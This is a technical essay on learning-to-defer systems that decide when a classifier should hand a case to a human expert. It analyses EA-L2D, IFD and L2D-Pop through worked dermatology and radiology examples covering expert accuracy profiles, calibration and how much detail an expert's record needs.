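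The role of the variances is less obvious. An expert who is right on 149 of 168 melanomas has the same mean as D, 0.88, but a standard deviation of only 0.025. If the prior describes the experts well, the mean is exactly the probability that the expert's next answer in that class is right. D and the more experienced expert are then equally likely to be right on the next melanoma, so the variance should make no difference to a single decision. It matters to the rejector because the loss gives less credit for deferring to an expert with an uncertain record.

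### From six numbers to a choice of expert

The small network takes $z(x,E)$ and returns one number, $g_\perp(x,E)$, the score for deferring this case to this expert. The deferral margin is the difference between that score and the model's highest class score:

$$\Delta_j(x)=g_\perp(x,E_j)-\max_k g_k(x).$$

When several experts are available, the system runs the same network once for each of them and picks the expert with the largest margin. It defers to that expert if the margin is above a threshold, and otherwise gives the model's answer.

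Suppose the model's top class score on the example photograph is 2.0, and the network scores D at 1.8, G at 1.6 and F at 0.4. The margins are $-0.2$, $-0.4$ and $-1.6$, so D ranks first. With the usual threshold of zero, the system would still keep the case. If the clinic lowers the threshold to $-0.3$, the case goes to D. These scores are invented, but they were chosen to give negative margins because, with unlimited data, the loss that EA-L2D and IFD use pushes every margin below zero.

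The threshold also controls how much work the experts get. A clinic whose dermatologists have time for 20 percent of the photographs can calculate the largest margin for each photograph in a typical week and set the threshold so that 20 percent of these margins are above it. Researchers also vary the threshold to measure a method's accuracy at different workloads.

Subtracting the model's top score doesn't affect the choice between D, G and F, because that score is the same for all three. The subtraction is needed to decide whether to defer at all, and to compare one photograph with another.

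The system scores experts one at a time, so a strong colleague no longer lowers everyone else's share of the softmax. D's score stays the same whether D is alone on duty or one of twenty.

### Training without the expert's answers

The network has to learn which combinations of six numbers justify deferral. L2D-Pop keeps the reward of the softmax surrogate, so training requires the expert's answer on the training photograph itself. Researchers call this answer a *query answer* to distinguish it from the answers in the context set.

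EA-L2D and IFD replace "the expert answered this photograph correctly" with "the true class of this photograph is the expert's estimated best class". The loss for one photograph and one expert is

$$L=-\log p_y(x,E)\;-\;w_y(E)\;\mathbb{1}[\text{best}(E)=y]\;\log p_\perp(x,E).$$

Only the factors in front of $\log p_\perp$ differ from the softmax surrogate. The weight $w_y(E)$ is a lower confidence bound on the expert's accuracy, a deliberately cautious estimate:

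$$w_y(E)=\max\big(0,\;\mu_y-\alpha\,\sigma_y\big).$$

Strong and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, so the weight is the mean minus one standard deviation. For D's melanomas this is $0.88-0.076$, or 0.81. Under the flat prior, D's true accuracy on melanomas has about an 85 percent probability of being higher than that. The bound is meant to stop the system from deferring too much because of a short and lucky record.

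| Right answers in a class | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight if this is the best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0.50 | 0.289 | 0.21 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.236 | 0.43 |
| 6 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.116 | 0.30 |
| 14 of 15 | 0.88 | 0.076 | 0.81 |
| 140 of 150 | 0.93 | 0.021 | 0.91 |

During training, the program draws a batch of photographs and a sample of experts and averages the loss over them. When it pairs a photograph with D, the loss rewards deferral with weight 0.81 if the photograph shows a melanoma and 0 if it shows a mole.

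Replacing D's real answers with the profile makes the reward less noisy. On melanomas, the real answers would give a reward of 1 about nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, and the network would have to average out the difference over many photographs. The profile gives a reward of 0.81 every time. The drawback is that every melanoma gets the same reward, including any kind that D regularly misses.

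The restriction to the best class matters more. D is right on about a third of the moles, so deferring them would earn an average reward of 0.35 if the loss used D's real answers, but here it earns zero. For a specialist like D, that may be a tolerable simplification. But dermatologist J is a generalist who is right on 14 of 15 melanomas, 13 of 15 moles and 13 of 15 others, which makes J by far the most useful colleague in the clinic. In training, J produces the same rewards as D, 0.81 on melanomas and zero on the other two classes. J's six numbers include an accuracy of 0.82 at the model's top class when that class is mole, but the loss never rewards the network for deferring a mole to J.

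The proof that the softmax surrogate leads to the optimal rule doesn't carry over to this loss. The proof requires the "defer" reward to equal, on average, the expert's chance of being right, but the new reward includes only one class.

### How many answers the clinic saves

In practice, experts no longer have to label the training data. Strong and colleagues give the figures for Blood Cells, a collection of microscope images of eight types of blood cell. Each expert gives 120 answers for the context set, an average of 15 per cell type. A method that uses each expert's answer on every training image needs 11,959 answers per expert. At half a minute an image, a specialist needs one hour to label the context set and about a hundred hours to label the training set. With ten experts in training, the context sets require 1,200 answers in total, compared with 119,590 for labeling every training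 image.

The Blood Cells experts were simulated, so nobody spent those hours. The figures are what a hospital would have to collect to repeat the exercise with its own staff. Under either method, the hospital would also need the true class of all 11,959 images, because the classifier trains on them.

The comparison also somewhat favours EA-L2D. Since L2D-Pop can train on incomplete data, a hospital could ask each expert for only 500 query answers. Labelling everything takes 11,959, but nobody has shown that L2D-Pop needs that many to work well. A stricter test would give both methods the same number of answers per expert and compare their accuracy.

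Bary and colleagues report that, when data are scarce, their conformal method can match or beat trained deferral rules with up to 91.3 percent fewer expert answers. This is similar to the 99 percent reduction per expert in the Blood Cells figures, but the two percentages come from different comparisons, so they don't show which method needs fewer answers for the same accuracy. They do suggest that most of the expert effort in conventional training goes into the query answers, and that at least two quite different designs can do without them.

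Both EA-L2D and L2D-Pop need a context set for each new expert at run time, so the saving applies to training only.

### When an expert has no clear best class

Two of the six numbers describe the expert on their estimated best class, a third is the model's probability for that class, and the loss also depends on that class. It therefore matters that the best class is well defined. The first proposition in EA-L2D assumes that every expert has a unique best class, but the published algorithm takes the class with the highest mean and has no rule for ties.

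The rule fails most clearly when an expert hasn't answered anything yet. Under the flat prior, every class then has a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.083, so all the classes tie and most software picks the first one in the list. If the clinic stores its classes in the order melanoma, mole, other, the new expert's "best class" is melanoma, and the six numbers for the example photograph are 0.48, 0.48, 0.50, 0.083, 0.50 and 0.083. If the clinic stores them in reverse order, the best class is "other" and the second number falls from 0.48 to 0.12. The "defer" score will generally change as well, even though the expert, the photograph and the model are the same.

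Ties are also common among experts who have answered. Suppose a generalist answers 15 cases in each class and is right on 70 percent of cases in every class. Two or more classes will tie for first place in about 23 percent of such context sets with three classes, and in about 36 percent with eight, as on Blood Cells. If a generalist is right on 12 melanomas, 12 moles and 11 others, the training loss gives deferral a weight of 0.66 on melanomas and zero on moles, only because melanoma comes first in the list. Specialists like D rarely produce ties because they have a clear best class.

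Several repairs would restore the invariance. The program could run the network once for each tied class and average the scores, which gives the same result whatever the order of the classes. It could also choose the tied class to which the model gives the highest probability. For an expert without any answers, the best class would then be the model's top class on every photograph, which favors the expert. Choosing the tied class with the lowest probability counts against the expert. Choosing at random removes the systematic preference for the first class, but the same photograph could get different decisions on different days.

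An unbalanced context set causes a related problem even without ties, because the ranking uses the mean and ignores the variance. A rare diagnosis with one right answer out of one has a mean of 0.67, so it ranks above a common diagnosis with 10 right answers out of 15, which has a mean of 0.65. A weak expert's best class can even be one in which they have answered no cases, because the starting mean of 0.50 is higher than the 0.47 that comes from 7 right answers out of 15. A clinic can avoid both problems by collecting the same number of cases in each class. It could also rank the classes by the lower confidence bound, which is 0.43 for one out of one and 0.53 for 10 out of 15, so the class with more cases would rank higher. However, the bound does not resolve exact ties, and an expert with no answers would still need one of the repairs above.

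### What changed between EA-L2D and IFD

Strong and colleagues released the EA-L2D preprint in February 2025 and revised it that May. Its third version has a new title, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*. The ML Anthology catalogue lists it at ICLR 2026 with the same five authors.

The calculation changed little. EA-L2D already had the Beta profile, the six inputs, the loss with its lower confidence bound and the choice of the largest margin. IFD's main addition is the symmetry argument for why the design should work. The argument also generalizes the idea of roles, which makes the six numbers one choice among many. A designer can add any number that the program reads at a role, or any summary that ignores the order of the classes, and the proof still holds.

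*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* also reports testing IFD on more than simulated experts. Its experiments include ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with answers from human annotators. The two methods share their authors and nearly all of their design, so good results for both support that design less strongly than results from two independent groups would.

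## When an expert's measured accuracy is enough to decide

The rejector in EA-L2D and IFD uses only part of an expert's profile. To judge how much this worsens its decisions, we first need to know how well a rule could decide using the whole profile, and under what conditions it would need no other information about the expert.

The expert's chance of being right on a photograph is the probability of each class times the expert's chance of recognising that class in that photograph, summed over the classes. The classifier estimates the class probabilities. The expert's profile contains only their average accuracy over all photographs of each class, not their chance of recognising the class in a particular photograph.

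The *class-level assumption* closes this gap. It says that within one true class, the expert is equally likely to be right on every case. The second factor is then the same number $\theta_k$ for every photograph of class $k$, and the optimal rule becomes: defer when

$$\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\;\theta_k\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

This rule depends on the expert only through the $K$ accuracies. A clinic can compute the left-hand side without training a rejector by replacing the probabilities with the model's outputs $\rho_k$ and the accuracies with the profile means $\mu_k$. We call the resulting rule the *full-profile rule*.

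For dermatologist D, who recognises 90 percent of melanomas and 35 percent of everything else, the sum is $0.35+0.55p$ when the model gives melanoma the probability $p$. If melanoma is the model's top class, D's chance of being right is at least $p$ when $p$ is no higher than 0.78, so D should get the photographs up to that level and the model should keep those above it. For an expert who is equally accurate in every class, the sum equals that accuracy, because the class probabilities add up to 1. Someone who is right on 80 percent of each class should get exactly the cases on which the model's top probability is at most 0.80.

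### The premises

The full-profile rule makes the best decision if five things are true:

1. Within each class, the expert's chance of being right doesn't vary from case to case.
2. The model's class probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the classes occur as often as the probabilities indicate.
3. The profile gives the expert's true accuracies.
4. The expert performs on deferred cases as on the context set.
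5. Every mistake costs the same, and asking the expert is free.

Small errors in the profile have a limited effect. The expert's estimated chance of being right is a weighted average of the profile's entries, so if every entry is within 0.05 of the truth, the estimate is too. The rule can then choose wrongly only when the expert's true chance and the model's differ by 0.05 or less, so a wrong choice lowers the chance of a correct answer by at most 0.05. For example, D's accuracy on moles is estimated at 0.41 from the 45 context answers, but its true value is 0.35. On the example photograph (0.48 melanoma, 0.40 mole, 0.12 other), D's estimated chance of being right is 0.63, close to the true 0.61.

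The expert must also work under the same conditions in the test as on duty. The sum over classes also covers an expert who has information that the model lacks, because it averages over whatever the expert learns. But the context set has to offer the same information. Suppose D recognises 35 percent of moles from old photographs and 60 percent when the patient is in the room to answer questions. On a photograph with probabilities of 0.80 for melanoma and 0.20 for mole, the profile from old photographs gives D a 0.79 chance, so the rule keeps the case. D's real chance is 0.84. (An expert's skill can also drift after the test, which makes the profile wrong in the same way.)

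A change in the mix of patients, however, does not change a class profile. D was right on 25 of the 45 context photographs, or 56 percent. With the same accuracy in each class, D would be right on only 38 percent of photographs in a clinic where 80 percent of the patients have moles, 5 percent have melanomas and 15 percent have something else. This is a good reason to record accuracy by class even for an expert with no obvious specialty.

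The premise of equal costs is the easiest to relax. A fee for asking the expert can be subtracted from the left-hand side, and Mozannar and Sontag let this fee vary from case to case. Class-dependent costs require the class-specific comparison from the missed-melanoma example.

### Calibration on every class

A classifier's outputs are rarely the exact class probabilities for a photograph. The rule needs something weaker. Take all the photographs to which the model gives the same list of probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$. If the model is calibrated, a share $p_k$ of them belongs to class $k$. Under the class-level assumption, the expert's accuracy over this group of photographs is

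$$P\big(m=y\mid \rho(x)=p,\,E\big)=\sum_k p_k\,\theta_k.$$

The full-profile rule is then the best rule that uses only the model's outputs and the profile. A rule that also used the photograph might do better if the classifier missed something in it.

This argument also doesn't need the full class-level assumption. The expert's accuracy can vary within a class, as long as the variation is unrelated to the model's outputs. For instance, if D does worse on photographs from an old camera, but the model's probabilities for those photographs look like those for the rest of the class, the profile's average is still the right number to use.

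Overconfidence is a common form of miscalibration. Suppose the model reports 0.85 for melanoma on photographs where melanoma is the answer only 70 percent of the time. Under the rule, D's estimated chance of being right is 0.82, which is below 0.85, so the model keeps these cases. D would actually be right on 73.5 percent of them, compared with 70 percent for the model, so the clinic loses 3.5 correct diagnoses per hundred such cases.

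A common check is whether the model is right 80 percent of the time when its top probability is 0.80. Passing this check isn't enough here, because the sum uses the probability of every class. Suppose the model reports 0.48 for melanoma, 0.40 for mole and 0.12 for other, and the true frequencies are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40. The top probability is right, but the other two are swapped. The rule computes a 0.57 chance that G, the mole specialist, is correct, so it defers. G's real chance is 0.416, which is below the model's 0.48, so the system should have kept the case.

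The change in the patient mix that left the profile intact can also make the model's probabilities wrong. Suppose the model was trained on equal numbers of melanomas and moles, but the clinic sees nine moles for every melanoma. If the model reports 0.60 for melanoma and 0.40 for mole on a photograph, the correct probabilities in this clinic are 0.14 and 0.86. The rule puts D's chance of being right at 0.68 and defers. D's actual chance is 0.43, while answering "mole" would be right 86 percent of the time.

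With unlimited data, training satisfies this premise. Strong and colleagues prove that the class outputs are proportional to the true class probabilities when their loss is at its minimum. That guarantee doesn't extend to a network trained on a few thousand images or one moved to another hospital. But a clinic can still test calibration on labelled photographs without asking any expert for an answer.

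### Why six numbers are too few

Dermatologists F and H had the same six numbers, although only H should have received the case. A larger example shows how much two such experts can differ. The model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four classes, and experts L and Q have each answered 18 cases per class.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
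| L's right answers out of 18 | 9 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| L's mean accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Q's right answers out of 18 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Q's mean accuracy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Class 1 is the model's top class and class 4 is the best class of both experts. L and Q have the same record in both classes, so all six numbers match. Their chances of being right do not:

$$\begin{aligned}
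\text{L:}\quad & 0.4\times0.50+0.3\times0.90+0.2\times0.90+0.1\times0.95=0.745\\
\text{Q:}\quad & 0.4\times0.50+0.3\times0.10+0.2\times0.10+0.1\times0.95=0.345
\end{aligned}$$

The model's own chance of being correct is 0.40, so the system should defer to L and not to Q. A rule that uses only the six numbers must treat the two experts alike. Deferring to both loses 5.5 correct answers per hundred such cases with Q, while deferring to neither loses 34.5 per hundred with L. Training can only teach the network which mistake loses fewer correct answers. If experts like L and Q were equally common, their average chance of being correct would be 0.545, so the best six-number rule would defer to both, even though it should always keep these cases when the expert is Q.

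One can work out when the six numbers do settle the matter. Write $t$ for the model's top class and $b$ for the expert's best class, and suppose they differ. The six numbers fix two terms of the sum. The accuracies in the remaining classes could be anything from 0 up to $\mu_b$, since $b$ is the best class. The expert's chance therefore lies between

$$\rho_t\mu_t+\rho_b\mu_b\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_t\mu_t+\rho_b\mu_b+(1-\rho_t-\rho_b)\,\mu_b.$$

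For L and Q, this range is 0.295 to 0.77. The decision is certain only if the model's top probability is outside the range, which is likely when the model gives little probability to the other classes. If the model gave 0.50 to class 1, 0.45 to class 4 and 0.05 to the rest, their range would be 0.68 to 0.73. Both experts should then get the case, because 0.50 is below the range, and a six-number rule could give the correct decision.

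The problem remains even with only two classes. Suppose the model gives disease a probability of 0.60, and two readers each recognise 80 percent of diseased patients. The first also recognises 75 percent of healthy patients, so has a 0.78 chance of being right. The second says "disease" for most patients and recognises only 10 percent of healthy ones, so has a 0.52 chance. Disease is both readers' best class and the model's top class, so the six numbers don't include either reader's accuracy on healthy patients.

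The main comparison in Strong and colleagues' medical experiments can't reveal this weakness, because the simulated experts have very regular profiles. Each is always right in one class and has the same lower accuracy in all the others. When the model's top class isn't the expert's specialty, the expert's accuracy in that class is also their accuracy in every other class outside the specialty, so the six numbers determine the whole profile. When the top class is the specialty, the inputs don't include the lower accuracy, but it is the same for every expert in an experiment, so the network can learn it in training. Good results with these experts don't show that six numbers would be enough for real dermatologists with more uneven strengths.

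The conformal method of Bary and colleagues uses more of the record. It scores an expert by accuracy on past cases for which both the true class and the expert's answer are on the model's list of plausible classes. Suppose the list contains classes 1 to 3 and all mistakes by L and Q stay within those classes. L would score 43 out of 54, or 0.80, and Q 11 out of 54, or 0.20, so the method would correctly select L.

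But the condition on the expert's answer can reverse the result. Q may have done so well on class 4 by answering "class 4" most of the time. If Q's wrong answers on the first three classes were all "class 4", the method discards them all. Only the 11 right answers remain, so Q scores 1.00 and the system asks Q instead of L. The full-profile rule avoids this because a wrong answer to a class 2 case lowers the accuracy for class 2, whatever the answer was. It also weights each class by the model's probability, while the conformal score weights classes by how often they occur among the past cases that remain.

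### The rule that the EA-L2D loss teaches

Both the inputs and the loss in EA-L2D contribute to the problem. The loss rewards deferral only when the true class is the expert's best class, and this would determine what the network learns even with unlimited data.

Let the context sets grow without limit. The estimated best class then becomes the true best class $b$, provided that the expert has only one, and the cautious weight in the loss becomes the true accuracy $\theta_b$. Averaged over all cases with the same $x$, the loss is

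$$-\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\,\log p_k(x)\;-\;P(y=b\mid x)\,\theta_b\,\log p_\perp(x,E).$$

This has the same form as the average of the softmax surrogate, so the same argument applies: the shares at the minimum are proportional to the weights. The weight on "defer" is now $P(y=b\mid x)\,\theta_b$, and the trained system defers when

$$P(y=b\mid x)\,\theta_b\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

This is the rule in Theorem C.3, in the appendix to Strong and colleagues' paper. The theorem's classifier correctly picks the most probable class, but the deferral rule is not optimal. The rule's left-hand side is only one term of the full sum, so it omits every case in which the expert would be right and the true class is not the most probable one.

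At the default threshold, the condition holds only if the expert is perfect in the best class *and* that class is the model's top class, because $P(y=b\mid x)$ can't exceed the highest class probability and $\theta_b$ can't exceed 1. With a real context set, the condition never holds, because no finite record gives a weight of 1. Even an expert who is right on 15 out of 15 cases has a weight of only 0.89. A network that learned the rule exactly would therefore never defer at the default threshold, even when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. For example, it wouldn't defer to D on a photograph where D has a 0.614 chance of being right and the model has a 0.48 chance.

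The clinic can still lower the threshold, so the order of the margins matters. At the minimum of the loss, the deferral margin has a simple formula:

$$\Delta(x,E)=\log\frac{P(y=b\mid x)\;w_b}{\max_k P(y=k\mid x)},$$

where $w_b$ is the weight from the expert's record, or $\theta_b$ with unlimited context. For the example photograph and a weight of 0.81, the formula gives the same margins as the invented scores did earlier, and it ranks D, G and F in the right order. The formula favours experts whose specialty the model considers likely, and that is often a sensible preference.

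It also has a blind spot. When the expert's best class is the model's top class, the two probabilities cancel and only $w_b$ is left. Every photograph with melanoma on top then gets the same margin for D, no matter how sure the model is. With unlimited context, that margin is $\log 0.90$, or $-0.11$:

| Model's probability for melanoma | D's chance of being right | Change in accuracy if D takes the case | Margin for D |
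|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.614 | +0.134 | −0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.735 | +0.035 | −0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.845 | −0.055 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.895 | −0.096 | −0.11 |

A clinic that can defer only a few cases would want D to see the photographs in the first row. The clinic can't identify them from the margin, and using it may well send D the nearly certain melanomas, on which the model does better. This matters less with the simulated specialists, who are never wrong in their best class. Sending them a near-certain case from that class causes no errors, though it uses up time that a harder case needed.

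Two of the six inputs, the expert's accuracy at the model's top class and the variance of that accuracy, also drop out of the formula unless that class is the expert's best. This is surprising because Strong and colleagues say they want the network to learn a kind of rule that defers when the model is unsure of its top class and the expert is accurate in that class. Their loss rewards this only for the expert's single best class. Their illustration of the rejector looks more like the limiting rule. In it, the "defer" score is negative when the classifier is uncertain and the expert is highly competent, and positive when the classifier is confident and its answer falls in the expert's specialty. Two examples don't establish how a trained network usually behaves, and a network trained on limited data may differ from the formula in either direction.

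The system can also choose the expert who is less likely to be right. For example, the model might give a photograph 0.48 for mole, 0.40 for melanoma and 0.12 for other while G and the generalist J are both on duty. J's estimated chance of being right is 0.85 and G's is 0.63, but the system asks G because G's margin is $-0.2$ and J's is $-0.4$. J's margin is lower because J's best class is melanoma, which the model ranks second here.

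A small change to the loss would fix the limiting rule. If the reward for deferral were $w_y$ for every true class, instead of $w_y$ for the best class and zero for the rest, its average would approach $\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\,\theta_k$. Under the class-level assumption, this limit is the expert's actual chance of being right, and the proof for the softmax surrogate would apply again. The change requires no more answers from experts, because the profile already covers every class. The network would also need an input that separates L from Q, and the full-profile sum is the obvious candidate. With that sum, the clinic could compare it with the model's top probability and skip the rejector. A trained rejector would still be useful if it learned to correct for a miscalibrated model or an unreliable profile.

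### When the deferred cases are the hard ones

The argument so far relies on the class-level assumption, which is its hardest premise to defend. A deferral rule defers the cases on which the model is unsure, rather than a random sample, and some of those cases are unclear to everyone.

Suppose 80 percent of the cases in every class are easy and 20 percent are hard. An expert is right on 95 percent of the easy cases and 70 percent of the hard ones. A large context set with the same mix gives this expert an accuracy of

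$$0.80\times0.95+0.20\times0.70=0.90$$

in every class. The model is right on 97 percent of the easy cases and 75 percent of the hard ones, and it is calibrated, so those are also its top probabilities.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy | 97% | 75% | 92.6% |
| Expert's true accuracy | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Expert's accuracy in the profile | 90% | 90% | 90% |

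The full-profile rule keeps the easy cases, where the model's accuracy of 0.97 is higher than the expert's measured 0.90, and defers the hard ones, where the model's accuracy is 0.75. Out of 1,000 cases, the model alone would get 926 right. With deferral, the system gets 916 right, ten fewer, though the clinic would have predicted 956 from the expert's profile.

Every other premise holds in this example. The model is calibrated, the profile is accurate as an average, and the expert hasn't changed. A longer record would only confirm the 90 percent. The clinic needs to know the expert's accuracy on cases like those it defers, which requires a more detailed record than one number per class.

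The size of the error has a general formula. Within class $k$, the expert's accuracy on deferred cases is

$$P(m=y\mid y=k,\text{ deferred})=\theta_k+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{1}[m=y],\,\mathbb{1}[\text{deferred}]\;\big|\;y=k\big)}{P(\text{deferred}\mid y=k)}.$$

The covariance is negative when the expert does worse on the cases that the rule hands over. In the example it is $0.14-0.90\times0.20=-0.04$. Dividing by the deferred share of 0.20 gives $-0.20$, which lowers the accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70. For a given covariance, the error is larger when the clinic defers fewer cases. A clinic that defers only a few very uncertain cases is therefore relying on the class average where it may be least accurate.

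The covariance can also be positive. In Mozannar and Sontag's example with two groups of patients, the expert is perfect on the larger group. If that group makes up 60 percent of each class and the expert is right on half of the smaller group, the profile lists 80 percent accuracy for every class. With a classifier that is right on 50 percent of the larger group and 98 percent of the smaller one, the rule defers the larger group and keeps the smaller. The system gets 992 out of 1,000 cases right, compared with the 872 expected from the profile. Every deferral decision is correct even though the class-level assumption is badly wrong, because the expert is most accurate on the group where the classifier is least accurate.

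That result depends on a classifier that has already learned to concentrate on the smaller group. Training with the softmax surrogate can produce such a classifier, because the expert's answers on the training cases indicate which ones the expert can handle. A loss that uses only a class profile rewards deferral equally for every case in a class, so it can't distinguish the two groups. Class accuracies may therefore be enough to decide who should answer a case but not enough to train a classifier that complements the expert.

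Simulated experts can't show how often real experts and models struggle with the same cases. In the medical experiments of Strong and colleagues, a simulated expert's chance of being right depends only on the true class of the image, so the class-level assumption is true by construction. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that IFD generalises better to new experts than the alternatives on the human answers in ImageNet-16H. This is some evidence that class accuracies are useful when the experts are real people. It doesn't establish that the assumption holds for them, because a method can outperform the alternatives and still misroute some of the hard cases.

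Strong and colleagues concede that a summary by class may describe an expert more coarsely than a detailed learned description. They defend the summary because it is easy to interpret and because, in their results, the learned descriptions of L2D-Pop did worse with unfamiliar experts. They also expect that better learned descriptions could improve on the summary if they can be obtained from little data. The defence is reasonable for experts who differ mainly in which diagnoses they know well, but weaker for dermatologists with similar training, who may all recognise typical melanomas and differ mostly on unusual ones.

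## How finely an expert's record should depend on the case

A hospital could summarise an expert's past answers as a single overall accuracy, an accuracy for each class, or a more detailed record of which cases within a class the expert gets wrong. A more detailed record can capture real differences between experts, but it requires estimating more quantities from the same answers, so each estimate is less reliable.

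Suppose a hospital sorts chest X-rays into three classes, pneumonia, heart failure and healthy. In every class, three quarters of the images come from a new scanner and the rest from an old one. Two radiologists, T and U, are each right on 75 percent of the images in each disease class and on all the healthy ones. T sometimes mistakes one disease for the other, equally often on images from both scanners. U makes no mistakes on images from the new scanner but calls every image from the old scanner healthy.

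For one group of images, the model gives probabilities of 0.48 for pneumonia, 0.40 for heart failure and 0.12 for healthy, and these are calibrated on both scanners. T has a 0.78 chance of being right on such an image. U has a 1.00 chance on images from the new scanner and a 0.12 chance on images from the old one. Out of a hundred such images, either radiologist alone would get 78 right. Sending the new scanner's images to U and the old scanner's to T would get about 94 right. Even if U were the only radiologist on duty, the hospital could get 87 right by using the model to classify the old scanner's images.

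### Four levels of detail

The coarsest record is one overall accuracy. On a context set with 40 images per class, T and U each get 100 of 120 right, or 83 percent. This number shows who is better on average, but it can be the same for a pneumonia specialist and a heart failure specialist. It also takes the fewest answers to estimate. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, so for an accuracy near 75 percent, about 75 answers give a standard error of five percentage points.

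Recording accuracy by class separates the two specialists, but T and U still have identical records. The same precision now requires 75 answers in each class, or 225 across this hospital's three classes.

A *confusion matrix* also keeps the wrong answers. It counts how often the expert gives each answer for each true class:

| True class | T's answers: pneumonia / heart failure / healthy | U's answers: pneumonia / heart failure / healthy |
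|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (40 images) | 30 / 10 / 0 | 30 / 0 / 10 |
| Heart failure (40 images) | 10 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 30 / 10 |
| Healthy (40 images) | 0 / 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 40 |

The hospital can build the matrix without collecting more answers, because it already has the wrong ones, but measuring a rare confusion well takes a long record. The matrix distinguishes T from U, but this doesn't affect the optimal rule if all mistakes are equally bad. That rule uses only the chance of recognising each class, so both radiologists still score 0.78.

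The matrix becomes useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose calling a sick patient healthy counts as three ordinary mistakes. On the example image, the expected loss is 0.22 for T, 0.66 for U and 0.52 for the model's own answer, "pneumonia", so the hospital should defer to T but not to U. But the matrix doesn't include scanners, so the hospital can't tell from it that U is perfectly reliable on three quarters of the images.

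The finest of these records depends on the new case. It gives each past answer $b$ a weight $w_b(x)$ that is larger when the old image resembles the new image $x$:

$$\hat a(x,E)=\sum_b w_b(x)\;\mathbb{1}[m_b=y_b],\qquad \sum_b w_b(x)=1.$$

Equal weights give the overall accuracy again. Take the 40 pneumonia images, 10 of them from the old scanner, and suppose a new image from the old scanner puts 90 percent of the weight on those 10. The weighted accuracy is then 0.10 for U and about 0.75 for T. (Some systems that route queries between language models use a simpler version, with one accuracy for each cluster of similar queries.)

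Weighting the answers reduces the effective sample size. If the answers are independent and about equally reliable, the weighted accuracy is as noisy as a plain average of $1/\sum_b w_b^2$ answers, which here is about 12 instead of 40. The record also needs a similarity measure that reflects the scanner, because a network may represent X-rays of two patients with similar lungs similarly even if they come from different machines.

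| Record | Different for T and U? | Answers for a standard error of five points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | 75 |
| Accuracy by class | No | 225 |
| Confusion matrix | Yes, in the kind of mistake | 225, more for rare confusions |
| Accuracy by class and scanner | Yes | 450, if the hospital chooses the images evenly |
| Weighted towards similar cases | Yes, if similarity reflects the scanner | 75 effective answers near each new case |

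### How L2D-Pop learns what to record

The designer of a class profile decides in advance what to measure. In L2D-Pop, Tailor and colleagues instead let a neural network learn from a group of training experts which features of past answers help predict new ones. They assume a new expert comes from the same population as the training experts. Radiologists with similar training, for instance, presumably share some patterns of skill.

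The *encoder* summarises an expert's context set in three steps. First, an image network converts each old image into a list of features. A second network then combines these features with the true class and the expert's answer into a list of 128 numbers. Finally, the encoder averages the lists over all $B$ items:

$$\psi(E)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b).$$

Here $\gamma$ stands for the first two steps. The rejector receives $\psi(E)$ together with the features of the new image. This design is a form of *neural process*, a network that takes a small data set as input and adapts its predictions to it without further training.

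The average can preserve more than the expert's accuracy on each class. One of the 128 numbers might rise with each correct answer on an image from an old scanner, and the rejector could use that number when the new image came from the same scanner. But the network has to fit everything that might matter about an expert into those 128 numbers before it receives the new image.

A second version of the encoder uses *cross-attention* to avoid this. It replaces the plain average with a weighted one that depends on the new image. In simplified form,

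$$\psi(x,E)=\sum_b w_b(x)\,\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b),\qquad w_b(x)=\frac{e^{s(x,x_b)}}{\sum_c e^{s(x,x_c)}},$$

where $s$ is a learned measure of similarity between images. The actual network computes eight such sets of weights in parallel. Unlike the simple weighted accuracy above, the result is a list of learned features with no fixed meaning, and the encoder's weights are generally tied to the positions of the classes.

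Training uses the softmax surrogate, summed over experts, with no separate signal for which old cases are similar. The network learns $s$ only to the extent that a better $s$ helps predict when the experts are right. If all the radiologists in training were like T, comparing scanners would not improve these predictions, so the network might send U the old scanner's images even though the context set contains U's mistakes.

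Training on real answers also lets the rejector learn weaknesses that experts share. If every radiologist does worse on the old scanner, the rejector can learn this from their answers to the training images and apply it to a newcomer whose context set has no old-scanner images. EA-L2D and IFD cannot learn this because their loss contains no expert answers to the training images.

The fine-tuning version has no encoder. It adjusts the average-expert model to each new expert in up to 20 small training steps, changing only the network's final layer. Tailor and colleagues also tried model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains the starting weights so that the model works well after a few of these steps. Models trained with MAML chose better cases to defer than those with ordinary fine-tuning, but balancing the classifier and the rejector was harder, so the main experiments use ordinary fine-tuning.

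The encoder takes longer to train than the average-expert model but predicts much faster than fine-tuning. On one data set, a pass through the training images took 149 seconds with the plain encoder and 40 seconds with the average-expert model. Predictions for 5,000 images took 15 seconds with the encoder and 248 seconds with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adjusts the network for each expert.

### What L2D-Pop achieved in its own experiments

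The first test in Tailor and colleagues used artificial points in three clusters, one of which was an even mixture of two classes that no classifier could separate. Three simulated experts were right 1, 80 and 95 percent of the time in every cluster. The average-expert baseline deferred the same region to all three experts. L2D-Pop deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole mixed cluster to the best.

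The main experiments used small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs and the skin lesions of HAM10000. Each simulated expert was perfect in one class (five for traffic signs). In the other classes, it was right with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed. The system trained on ten experts, with context sets of 50 cases (140 for skin lesions).

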